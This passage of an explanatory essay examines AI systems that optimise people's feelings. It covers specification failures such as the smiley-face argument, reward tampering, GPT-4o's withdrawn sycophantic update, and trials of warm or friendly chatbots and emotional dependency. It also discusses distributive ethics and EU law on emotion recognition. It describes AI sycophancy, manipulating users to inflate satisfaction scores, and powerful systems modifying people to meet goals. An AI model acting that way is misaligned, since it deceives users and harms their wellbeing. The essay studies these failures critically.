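ways to sort the rest into smiles and other things, and all of them fit the labels. For black-and-white pictures 256 dots square, $N$ is $2^{65{,}536}$. A learning program has to prefer some ways of sorting to others, and its preferences may differ from its makers'. No one would have labelled a molecular smiley face during training, because there weren't any. People exclude it easily because they know what they want the concept for, and the labels do not contain that knowledge.

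This argument shows that a machine is not guaranteed to learn the right concept, but not that it will learn a wrong one. There are just as many possible concepts in tasks that neural networks learn well. Developers can also collect more varied examples and ask people about unclear cases, which was roughly Hibbard's idea in 2004. But an optimising system will search for unusual cases that score highly, and the examples already collected are least informative about those cases.

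Yudkowsky then supposed that the machine's concept covered exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, as Hibbard had wanted. He argued that while the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This is the switch at $k=1$ in the simple model, and it happens even though the machine recognises smiles correctly. He thought the 2004 revision would fail in the same way, because the machine could mass-produce things that resembled its programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

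### The error that Hibbard admitted

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that momentary boosts may not produce lasting gains in wellbeing, because people habituate. By 2008, Hibbard had similarly revised his own proposal to say that machines should value people's "long-term life satisfaction". Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged that this idea was also mistaken, because a machine that worked by reinforcement would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy.

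He still thought the argument about smiley faces was wrong, and called it moot now that he had identified the true error. He was right that the two objections are different, because a smiley face is a false reading, while the modified people really would be satisfied.

Better recognition prevents a machine from mistaking pictures and mannequins for happy people, as long as recognition keeps up with the machine's ability to invent new fakes. It would also stop the machine from counting polite smiles as happiness. Wiring people's faces into permanent smiles would fool a perfect smile detector, but a perfect happiness detector would register their misery.

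A euphoric drug is harder to rule out because the pleasure is real. If it lasted for life and caused no harm, a hedonist would have to call it a success, while someone who rejected the experience machine would probably reject the drug too. A more accurate sensor cannot settle that disagreement, since both sides accept the reading. Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer* outlines a series of fallback goals for the machine, from smiling faces to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally doing what its makers mean. The goal of "true happiness" depends on a theory of wellbeing that nobody has given the machine.

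Hibbard's own objection also applies even if the system recognises happiness perfectly. It is the problem of adaptive preferences again, with a machine instead of an oppressor. An assistant that wore down the widower's hopes could earn high and accurate scores for satisfaction. Designers might have the system judge his future by the standards he holds today. That would prevent the manipulation, but it would also lower the assistant's score if he came to terms with his loss, since today he wants his wife back.

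*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) addresses a related problem called self-delusion, in which a machine that values its own observations can raise its score by tampering with them. Hibbard proposed that the machine instead learn a model of its surroundings and value what the model represents. Such a machine would gain nothing by holding a photograph of a happy man in front of its camera, because its model would include the photograph. The proposal requires assumptions about the environment, and Hibbard says it won't work in every environment. It handles false readings well, but it doesn't protect people whom the machine has actually changed, because an accurate model would represent them as satisfied.

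### Approval and flattery

A chatbot can easily raise its ratings by flattering people. Developers commonly train chatbots by showing people two responses, asking which they prefer, and making responses like the preferred one more likely. Anderson and colleagues argue that this works well when someone can judge success immediately, as with computer code. It works badly when people ask for advice about their lives, because the answer they want to hear may differ from the one that will help them. The results of such advice take months to appear and are hard to observe, so training relies on whatever feedback is plentiful, such as approval of the next reply.

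OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement that a user copied to the company's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. In a piece also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's description of the result as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI had also deliberately adjusted the model's personality, so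 the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company later decided to test for personality problems as it would for any other safety risk.

People noticed this failure within days because the flattery was obvious. A model that agreed with users only slightly too often would have been harder to notice, and might have kept its higher ratings. Complaints do not always push developers towards honesty. Anderson and colleagues observe that ChatGPT's users complained when it was too affirming and again when it became cold.

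### Warmth and accuracy

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even when it is not trained on approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five language models to imitate the warmer replies, then compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

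The originals had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points in the same analysis when the question had no personal remark. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Expressing anger or happiness did not change the gap significantly. A warm model is therefore most likely to mislead a user such as a grieving man who asks a medical question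 and suggests the wrong answer himself.

The controls make it likely that warmth caused the drop in accuracy. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. Shorter replies explained little of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the researchers instructed two models to be warm instead of retraining them, but by a smaller amount and not as consistently.

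The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy when made warmer. The researchers also tested only two ways of producing warmth, retraining and instructions, so their results do not prove that warmth always reduces accuracy. But the results show that a developer could make a chatbot warmer, run the usual tests and miss the loss of accuracy, because those tests do not include sad users with false beliefs.

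After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the formula, this means a higher discount factor, which should discourage flattery that users come to resent but would not discourage flattery they continue to enjoy. Anderson and colleagues suggest rewarding delayed outcomes such as progress towards a person's goals and less regret. Progress can sometimes be checked from outside, as when someone passes an exam. Regret is harder to use as a reward, because a chatbot can reduce it by helping people make better decisions or by assuring them afterwards that they were right.

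## Whether feeling better in the moment leads to wellbeing

If people who felt better after each conversation also did better over the following months, developers would have less need to reward delayed outcomes. The widower's assistant could safely learn from his mood at the end of a conversation, which is easy to record. Researchers have begun to test whether feeling better after conversations predicts doing better later by following chatbot users for several weeks.

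### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the UK. Participants talked to versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta language model, that differed in how strongly their replies invited friendship. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

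The researchers made these versions by altering the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it passes through many layers. From pairs of friendly and distant replies, the researchers learned a single list $v$, called a steering vector, which pushes the model towards friendliness. At one layer they replaced the usual numbers $a$ with

$$a'=a+\lambda v.$$

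The researchers used five values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1, where positive values made the model "relationship-seeking" and negative values made it "relationship-avoiding". They used a vector rather than a simpler written instruction because users can get a model to abandon an instruction, but in simulations they could barely change the vector's effect. The positive settings are realistic. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the median 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama with $\lambda=0.28$.

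In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version of the model each person got, whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about five weeks later.

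People who discussed emotional matters marked their mood on a grid before and after each conversation. Everyone rated the model after each conversation and rated their attachment to it once a week. The table compares the friendlier models with the more distant ones, in points out of 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Course over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell by 0.12 per conversation with the friendlier models |
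| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Gap shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Gap grew |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

The initial mood gain was small. Mood after talking to the distant models also fell, by a statistically insignificant 0.04 points per conversation. On these trends, the gap would have narrowed by about 1.5 points between the first conversation and the twentieth.

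Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, explains only about half of the change in engagement. Ratings of the friendlier models fell by 0.17 points per conversation as people tired of them, while ratings of the distant models rose by 0.19 as people came to appreciate them. A developer who compared the two on the first day would have overestimated the long-run advantage of friendliness almost threefold.

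The models with friendliness set to $\lambda=0.5$, below the maximum, were the most engaging and produced the most attachment. The friendliest model put some people off.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues suspected that friendly chatbots might also separate liking from wanting, though more mildly.

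The researchers measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model, and wanting by how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones, while people felt less understood over time. For 23% of participants, wanting rose as liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendlier model instead of a distant one. When they compared emotional conversations with a friendlier model to policy debates with a distant one, the figure was one in 11, an increase in risk of about nine percentage points.

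"Dependency" is a strong word for this evidence. The researchers classified people by the direction of their two trends, however slight the trends were. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good, and people can be sad that something is ending without depending on it.

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and 44% spent unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Friendlier models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than distant ones overall. They did increase the wish for future AI companionship, which is better evidence because that comparison was randomised. A chatbot can therefore make people want more of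 it while they enjoy it less, like a weak form of Parfit's drug, and a system rewarded for return visits would be rewarded for this effect.

### What the lack of benefit rules out

Before and after the month, participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. At the end, the friendlier and more distant groups had practically the same emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10).

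These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects of friendliness over a month. Everyone in the comparison used a chatbot, however, so both kinds of model might have helped or harmed people equally.

Nor do they prove that the pleasant moments were worthless. Suppose that each 2.5-point lift lasted an hour of a sixteen-hour waking day, on weekdays only. It would raise a person's average mood over the week by

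$$2.5\times\frac{1}{16}\times\frac{5}{7}\approx0.11$$

points out of 100. No trial of this size could detect that in a questionnaire about general wellbeing, yet a hedonist would count it as a real gain. The result does count against a more ambitious hope, which is that regular small lifts spread into the rest of life, so that someone who is cheered up every day sleeps better, worries less and sees more people. A company that advertises wellbeing usually means something of this kind.

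The topic of conversation mattered more than the friendliness of the model. After a month, people who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy, even though they had found the model more likeable at first. Compared with people who had only one session, those who debated policy did a little better and those who discussed their feelings did about the same. This suggests a missed opportunity more than direct harm, but that comparison was between trials and was not randomised.

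### Loneliness and time spent

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial with ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to have conversations on personal, non-personal or open topics.

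Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did socialising with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that every group used the chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a 2026 trial discussed below, loneliness fell even in the group without the product.

The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, so someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

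The randomised comparisons produced small effects. With time spent held constant, people who used the voice versions were less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. They were also less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even these figures need care, because the voice versions led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day instead of four and a half. Holding time constant therefore no longer compares the groups as they were randomised. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users.

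The trial's analysis also covers only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Most of the others missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, the remaining sample would make it look more welcome than it was.

Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whom people wanted to talk to. The share who would choose AI for personal matters rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77% (people could choose both). These preferences hardly changed among people who had discussed non-personal topics. The shift towards AI was largest in the personal group, although that group was less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything. Willingness to confide in a machine evidently differs from distress at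 being without it, so a trial that measured only one could miss a change in the other.

### Advice that people follow

A chatbot could also improve someone's life through the advice it gives, regardless of how the conversation feels. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested this with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with the same model. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

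By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the model's advice. The chatbot also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of them reported following it. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still said they had followed the advice. However, people may not follow all the advice an AI gives. *Tailored to you*, a 2026 paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which few people adopted poorly justified moral advice from an AI.

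Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. In the meantime, 6% to 8% of people in each condition crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, at similar rates regardless of topic.

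In this trial mood fell in the short term, and this change was no better a guide to later outcomes. Talking about a failing marriage is less pleasant than talking about gardening, but the drop in mood did not mean that the conversation had done lasting harm. A system trained to maximise mood at the end of a session would learn to steer people away from painful subjects.

People who followed the advice reported better wellbeing at the follow-up than people who did not, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or those with the energy to act may already have been improving. The personalised versions, which were given some facts about the user, led to slightly better wellbeing than the others (0.05 at follow-up) but no better than a chat about hobbies.

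### Assistants that agree too much

Training models on approval tends to make them flatter people. Anderson and colleagues cite 2026 work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models weakened people's intentions to help others and made people more dependent on the models.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a longer 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, separate from their experiments on warmth, that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person contacts and were more likely to return to the chatbot. Ruan and colleagues note that the study included a group without AI but mainly compared the flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so its main result concerns flattery rather than chatbots in general.

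If this result holds up, it points to a harm that measuring mood during conversations would miss. The widower's daughter tells him he is drinking too much, while the assistant tells him he is coping admirably. His mood may be excellent whenever he talks to the assistant, but his daughter's visits may become less welcome by comparison.

### Where chatbots have helped

Other findings are more encouraging. Kirk and colleagues cite *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues whose conclusion is its title. Such short-term relief is worth having, because a lonely evening is bad while it lasts. If the claim is only that a companion app makes an evening less lonely, how the user feels that evening is the outcome to measure. The trials with null results do not contradict that claim, because they measured general loneliness weeks later.

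*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) offers better evidence of a lasting benefit. It describes a semester-long randomised trial, at several institutions, of an AI tool designed to support wellbeing. Loneliness fell in both groups, but it fell more among people with the tool. Their positive affect also improved relative to the control group, but their negative affect did not. So some AI products may do lasting good, though this one seems to have increased pleasant feelings without reducing anxiety, anger or depressed mood.

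AI is also used to treat mental health problems. In 2025, researchers published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot designed for this purpose, in which the goal was a defined reduction in symptoms. Kirk and colleagues say that their findings apply to general-purpose AI used for emotional support, not to AI trained for therapy. When the goal is to reduce symptoms, researchers don't have to assume that pleasant sessions are useful. A session in which a patient faces a feared situation may be very unpleasant and still work, and a questionnaire some weeks later will show the improvement. However, trials of mental health apps often compare them with a waiting list, which can make the apps look more effective than they are, because people on the list know they are getting no treatment.

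### Assigned and chosen use

Nearly all these trials assigned people to a chatbot, whereas users of a real product have chosen it. Shi and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether this difference matters. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people, and the AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

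People who had asked for the AI and got it found the conversation more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI did not rate the conversation clearly better, though they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's messages scored the same for empathy in both groups on an automated rating, so the difference lay in how people received them. A trial that assigns everyone to a chatbot averages the responses of people who wanted one with those of people who didn't, so it may understate how much willing users enjoy it.

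Willing users do not necessarily gain more in the long run. People who choose a chatbot may be avoiding company that would do them more good, or they may have no one else to talk to. A simple comparison with people who don't use one cannot settle this, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Shi and colleagues also found that one conversation affected people's later choices, whatever they had wanted at first. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

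The short length of the trials is a more serious limitation. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations a month would be too small to detect in a four-week trial, but if it continued at that rate it would reach 0.24 after a year, which is enough to matter. Some changes, such as the fading of friendships or grief, usually take years. Most of the outcomes are also self-reported, and participants may say that they followed a chatbot's advice, or that they feel better, because they think the researchers hope so.

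### When momentary feeling is a good enough guide

Mood can stand in for later wellbeing only if product changes that improve mood also improve later wellbeing. In three rough checks using the trials, the early effect never predicted a later effect in the same direction. Friendlier models improved mood by 2.5 points but had no detectable effect on emotional health. Discussing a problem instead of a hobby lowered wellbeing at first but made no difference after two or three weeks. Compared with policy debates, emotional topics made the model more likeable but left people very slightly worse off.

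Three comparisons are few, and the later effects were so close to zero that there was little to predict. But they are enough to shift the burden of proof to companies that claim lasting benefits based on users' mood after a conversation, since these trials tested for that link and did not find it.

How much it matters whether feeling better in the moment leads to wellbeing depends on the use. A music player for a dull afternoon, or a phone system designed to avoid infuriating callers, is meant to improve only the episode itself. Momentary feeling is therefore the right measure, and a developer need only check that the episode does not spoil the rest of the day. Treatment should be judged by symptoms some weeks later, and a patient's mood at the end of a session is at most a reason to ask whether something went wrong. Momentary feeling is least reliable for companionship and personal advice,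 where what the user does between conversations matters more than the conversations.

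## Whose wellbeing counts and who decides

The chatbot trials measured how chatbot users fared. Systems that act on feelings also help or harm other people, and often someone other than the user pays for the system.

### The user, the customer and everyone else

Suppose a hospital that underpays its night cleaners gives its staff an app that soothes them when they sound upset, and one user is a nurse who is angry about the cleaners' pay. The hospital is the customer, and it benefits if she calms down and stops complaining. The cleaners have never heard of the app, but they lose an ally if it works. The developer could truthfully report that the nurse felt better and the hospital was satisfied. A dashboard might show the hospital that she was angry without showing why. Cowie points out that such a record leaves out whether the anger is justified, which is the main moral question about it.

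Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, separates the people whose emotions a system reads from the organisation that operates it. Their interests may conflict from the start, as when an employer scores job applicants' expressions, or begin to conflict later. Ong imagines a school that tries to improve its teaching by installing software to detect pupils' engagement. Some teachers then penalise pupils who seem inattentive, including those with attention problems or trouble at home. A bank might also begin by reading customers' expressions to improve its service and end up using them to judge who is creditworthy. Ong wants operators to fix a purpose in advance and keep checking whether the system's effects match it.

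Relatives can benefit from a product that leaves the user worse off. Cowie mentions the concern that robot companions let friends and family avoid their responsibilities. But for a daughter exhausted by caring for a parent, a few free evenings could be one of the best things about such a robot.

### A happiness score that hides a loss

A call centre buys software that estimates its five agents' happiness from their voices and assigns calls to maximise the team's average score. Maria used to work in hotels and can sound cheerful while a customer shouts at her, so the software learns to send her all the angry callers. Her four colleagues have much easier days, and when the average rises, the manager announces that the wellbeing programme is working.

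The table gives each agent's true wellbeing from 0 to 10 under four arrangements. It assumes that one person's 5 equals another's, which is hard to establish in practice.

| Arrangement | Four colleagues | Maria | Total | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry callers go to whoever is free | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 3 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Maria takes all the angry callers | 8, 8, 7, 7 | 1 | 31 | 6.2 | 1 |
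| Her colleagues take them all | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Maria loses her job and a recording answers angry callers | 8, 8, 7, 7 | not counted | 30 | 7.5 | 7 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri found that computer scientists had discussed utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing, much more than principles such as doing no harm. The best argument for giving Maria all the angry callers is that it produces the highest total, because her colleagues gain eight points between them and she loses two. The objection is that Maria already had the least and receives none of the gain.

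The average is highest when she loses her job. Hibbard rejected average happiness as a goal because of a larger version of this danger.

Maximising the lowest score instead of the average, a rule called *maximin*, also favours dismissing Maria, because the lowest remaining score is 7. Suppose the company keeps counting her after she leaves, and unemployment lowers her score to 0. The average is then 6 and the lowest score is 0, so dismissal is no longer the best option under either rule. Designers therefore have to decide whose wellbeing counts before the system acts, and keep counting those people afterwards.

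If Maria keeps her job, maximin favours giving the angry callers to her colleagues. The total and the average are the same as in the original arrangement, so neither reflects her improvement from 3 to 5. But maximin is extreme, because it would reject a large benefit to four people if it lowered the score of the fifth, the worst off, by a hundredth of a point.

A compromise is to count everyone's gains but give more weight to gains by people who are worse off. One way is to add up the square roots of the scores:

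$$W=\sum_i\sqrt{w_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is person $i$'s wellbeing. A rise from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to $W$, while a rise from 7 to 8 adds only 0.18. But $W$ is 11.9 when Maria takes all the angry callers and 11.2 when her colleagues do, so giving them all to Maria still ranks higher. A steeper formula, $-\sum_i 1/w_i$, reverses the ranking, giving −1.54 when Maria takes the calls and −1.00 when her colleagues do. The instruction to give "priority to the worst off" is therefore incomplete until someone decides how much priority they get.

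A manager could also raise the measured average by hiring people the software rates as happy. Ong cites a test in which two commercial emotion-recognition programs rated African American sportsmen as showing more negative emotion than white sportsmen, even after accounting for how strongly they smiled. With such software, hiring fewer Black staff could raise the average.

### Acting only on what people endorse

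Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, Maria could object that nobody had asked her. Cowie quotes Baumann and Döring's principle that systems dealing with emotion should take no action that users, as autonomous persons, "do not or cannot endorse". They were mainly concerned with what happens to information about feelings, because people who know how someone feels can restrict that person's options in ways the person would not choose. They therefore propose a duty to respect people's control over who learns about their emotions, and a duty not to misuse that knowledge or exploit the vulnerabilities it reveals.

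The principle rules out much paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Even if the widower's assistant is right that he would be happier in a smaller house, it would violate the principle by quietly turning the conversation to something gloomy whenever he spoke fondly of his garden.

But a system that changes people's feelings can also change what they endorse, as oppression does when it produces adaptive preferences. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, one five-minute conversation with an AI shifted people's later choices. If only the widower's later view counts, almost anything a system does to him could be justified if it also makes him like it afterwards. If only his present view counts, no system may help him come to terms with his wife's death, because he does not yet want to.

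One answer is to look at how the change came about. Cowie uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's idea of *procedural independence*, freedom from influences that undermine a person's ability to reflect and decide rationally. The designers could tell the widower exactly how the assistant had influenced him and ask whether he still approved. If his approval depended on not knowing, it would not count. This test works well against deception and hidden steering. It is weaker when open influence wears a person down, because he may know all about it and still approve. In that case, the designers could describe the same treatment to similar people who have never used the assistant, since it cannot have affected their judgement.

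### Asking to be challenged

A system can respect a person's autonomy without being agreeable. A woman who is trying to finish a thesis might tell her assistant to challenge her whenever she makes excuses for not writing. When she later makes an excuse and the assistant questions it, she is annoyed. Her valence falls, and at that moment she doesn't endorse what the assistant is doing. She wants to be left alone, and Hibbard specifies in his notes for a talk, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, that machines should "leave us alone when we want".

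If the assistant gave in, it would defeat a plan she made herself, knowing fairly well how she would feel about it on a bad day. Holding her to the plan isn't paternalism, because the goal and the method are both hers. A desire theorist who gives priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole would agree.

Her earlier decision should not bind her completely, however, because she may learn something new after making it. If her father falls ill, for example, she has a good reason to stay away from her desk. She needs to be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps with a day's delay so that one bad afternoon does not end it. A delay of several months would hold her to the earlier decision for too long.

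### The limits of consent

In *Affective Computing*, a committee of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, proposes that systems designed for intimate relationships should not psychologically manipulate users unless the users know about it and have opted in. This protects people from secret manipulation, but someone who opts in on the first day can't know what six months of it will be like. By then, the manipulation may also have weakened their wish to stop.

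Consent means less when people have a lot to lose by refusing. Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?*, an article on Polish employment law, explains that an employee's consent to data processing is rarely enough, because dependence on the employer casts doubt on whether it was voluntary. A new employee might sign a consent form because she needs the job. Ong asks regulators to pay special attention to people who cannot opt out, such as job applicants and monitored students.

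A user also cannot consent for anyone else. The widower may accept a microphone in his kitchen, but it will also pick up his daughter's voice. Some users, such as young children and people with advanced dementia, cannot give informed consent. Someone else has to decide for them, so some paternalism is unavoidable, but the decision-maker can limit it, for instance by following what a person with dementia valued before the illness.

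### Is it a loss to be readable?

Maria's colleagues might dislike the software even if it never affected their work. Kumar, Aijaz and colleagues (2023), in *Opacity, Transparency, and the Ethics of Affective Computing*, argue that when machines can read people, those people lose *opacity*, the quality of being hard for a machine to know. Ideally, they think, people would be opaque to machines, which would themselves be transparent to people. Affective computing does the opposite, because software collects information about people's feelings by methods that few of them understand.

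On their account, opacity matters because it lets people decide whom to tell about their feelings, and so build trust. When the widower tells his daughter that he has been crying, it means more because he could have kept it to himself. Kumar and colleagues add that forced transparency makes people evasive and encourages self-censorship. They are especially concerned about vulnerable groups and minorities, who have no way of understanding how such systems reach decisions about them.

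Employees have to manage their faces even if today's software reads individuals too poorly to threaten their opacity, because an employer who trusts a bad reading can still act on it. A better objection to protecting opacity is that people constantly read one another, and being understood without having to explain is one of the pleasures of friendship. Kumar and colleagues accept that being transparent can serve a person's own needs, as an X-ray does, and that affective systems can help autistic people express their emotions. They would reject or modify a technology that threatens opacity unless it brings a substantial benefit.

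A device in the widower's kitchen might read his voice, store nothing, report to nobody and speak only when he asks it to. He might still find it creepy, but it is hard to say how it would make his life worse. The argument from opacity is much stronger when whoever reads a person's emotions has power over that person. Bouchagiar, in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*, applies the argument to the police and proposes a human right to opacity that would bar the state from accessing people's unconscious and pre-conscious emotions, whatever the public interest.

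### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. People in these places are often in no position to refuse. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In explaining the ban, lawmakers cited the imbalance of power at work and in education and the risk of unfavourable treatment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page.

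*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) interprets the ban but is not legally binding. It distinguishes between noting that a person is smiling, which is allowed, and concluding that the person is happy, which counts as recognising an emotion. A supermarket may not use cameras to track its employees' happiness, and a call centre may not track its agents' anger. The call centre may use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the results do not reach human resources and do not affect the working relationship.

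The Commission says that the medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition at work do not cover general wellbeing, job satisfaction or the general monitoring of stress, and that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited. Employers may use emotion recognition to assist employees with autism. They may also measure stress where it creates a specific danger, as when someone is handling dangerous chemicals, but may not use the data to assess performance.

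The ban may occasionally prevent an employer from noticing that someone is close to burnout. This loss is probably small, since faces and voices are poor guides to what individuals feel. Employers can still learn a good deal from an anonymous questionnaire.

The ban also has gaps. It covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not from the content of text. It protects staff and students but not customers, so a call centre may detect anger in its callers' voices. If the software then sent all the angry callers to Maria, the ban would not protect her, although other laws might. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that it is unclear whether the ban covers moods as well as emotions. The Commission's broad reading of "emotion" and its refusal to exempt wellbeing monitoring suggest that the ban would cover both.

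Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but does not generally ban it. The widower's assistant would therefore be legal unless it broke another rule, such as the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. As of October 2026, the workplace and education ban remains in force, but the EU has postponed the full duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to Forsal.pl's *AI odrzuciło twoje CV?*. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. In *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, Santiago (2026) reported on 2 October that the state was also moving to prohibit mood-predicting technology in the workplace.

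## What a rigorous welfare goal would have to state

A developer who complies with laws on emotion recognition still needs a goal that other people can check. In *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova doubts that we can get one by settling which theory of wellbeing is true and then measuring whatever it names. She calls hedonism, desire theories and objective lists *high theories*, because they are abstract and meant to cover everyone. When someone finds a counterexample, such as the mathematician who counts blades of grass, philosophers accept the odd verdict, complicate the theory or combine it with another. They never reply that the theory works only for some people or purposes. Their responses make the theories easier to defend but harder to measure.

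Alexandrova wants *mid-level theories* as well, which concern a particular kind of person, a particular purpose, or both. Her main example is children. A baby's wellbeing is hard to describe in terms of satisfied desires or rational virtue. In a 2017 book, she proposed that children do well when they both engage with the world as children do, with curiosity and emotional security, and develop the capacities they will need as adults. High theories supply some of the concepts, but nobody could deduce this account from them without knowing a lot about children.

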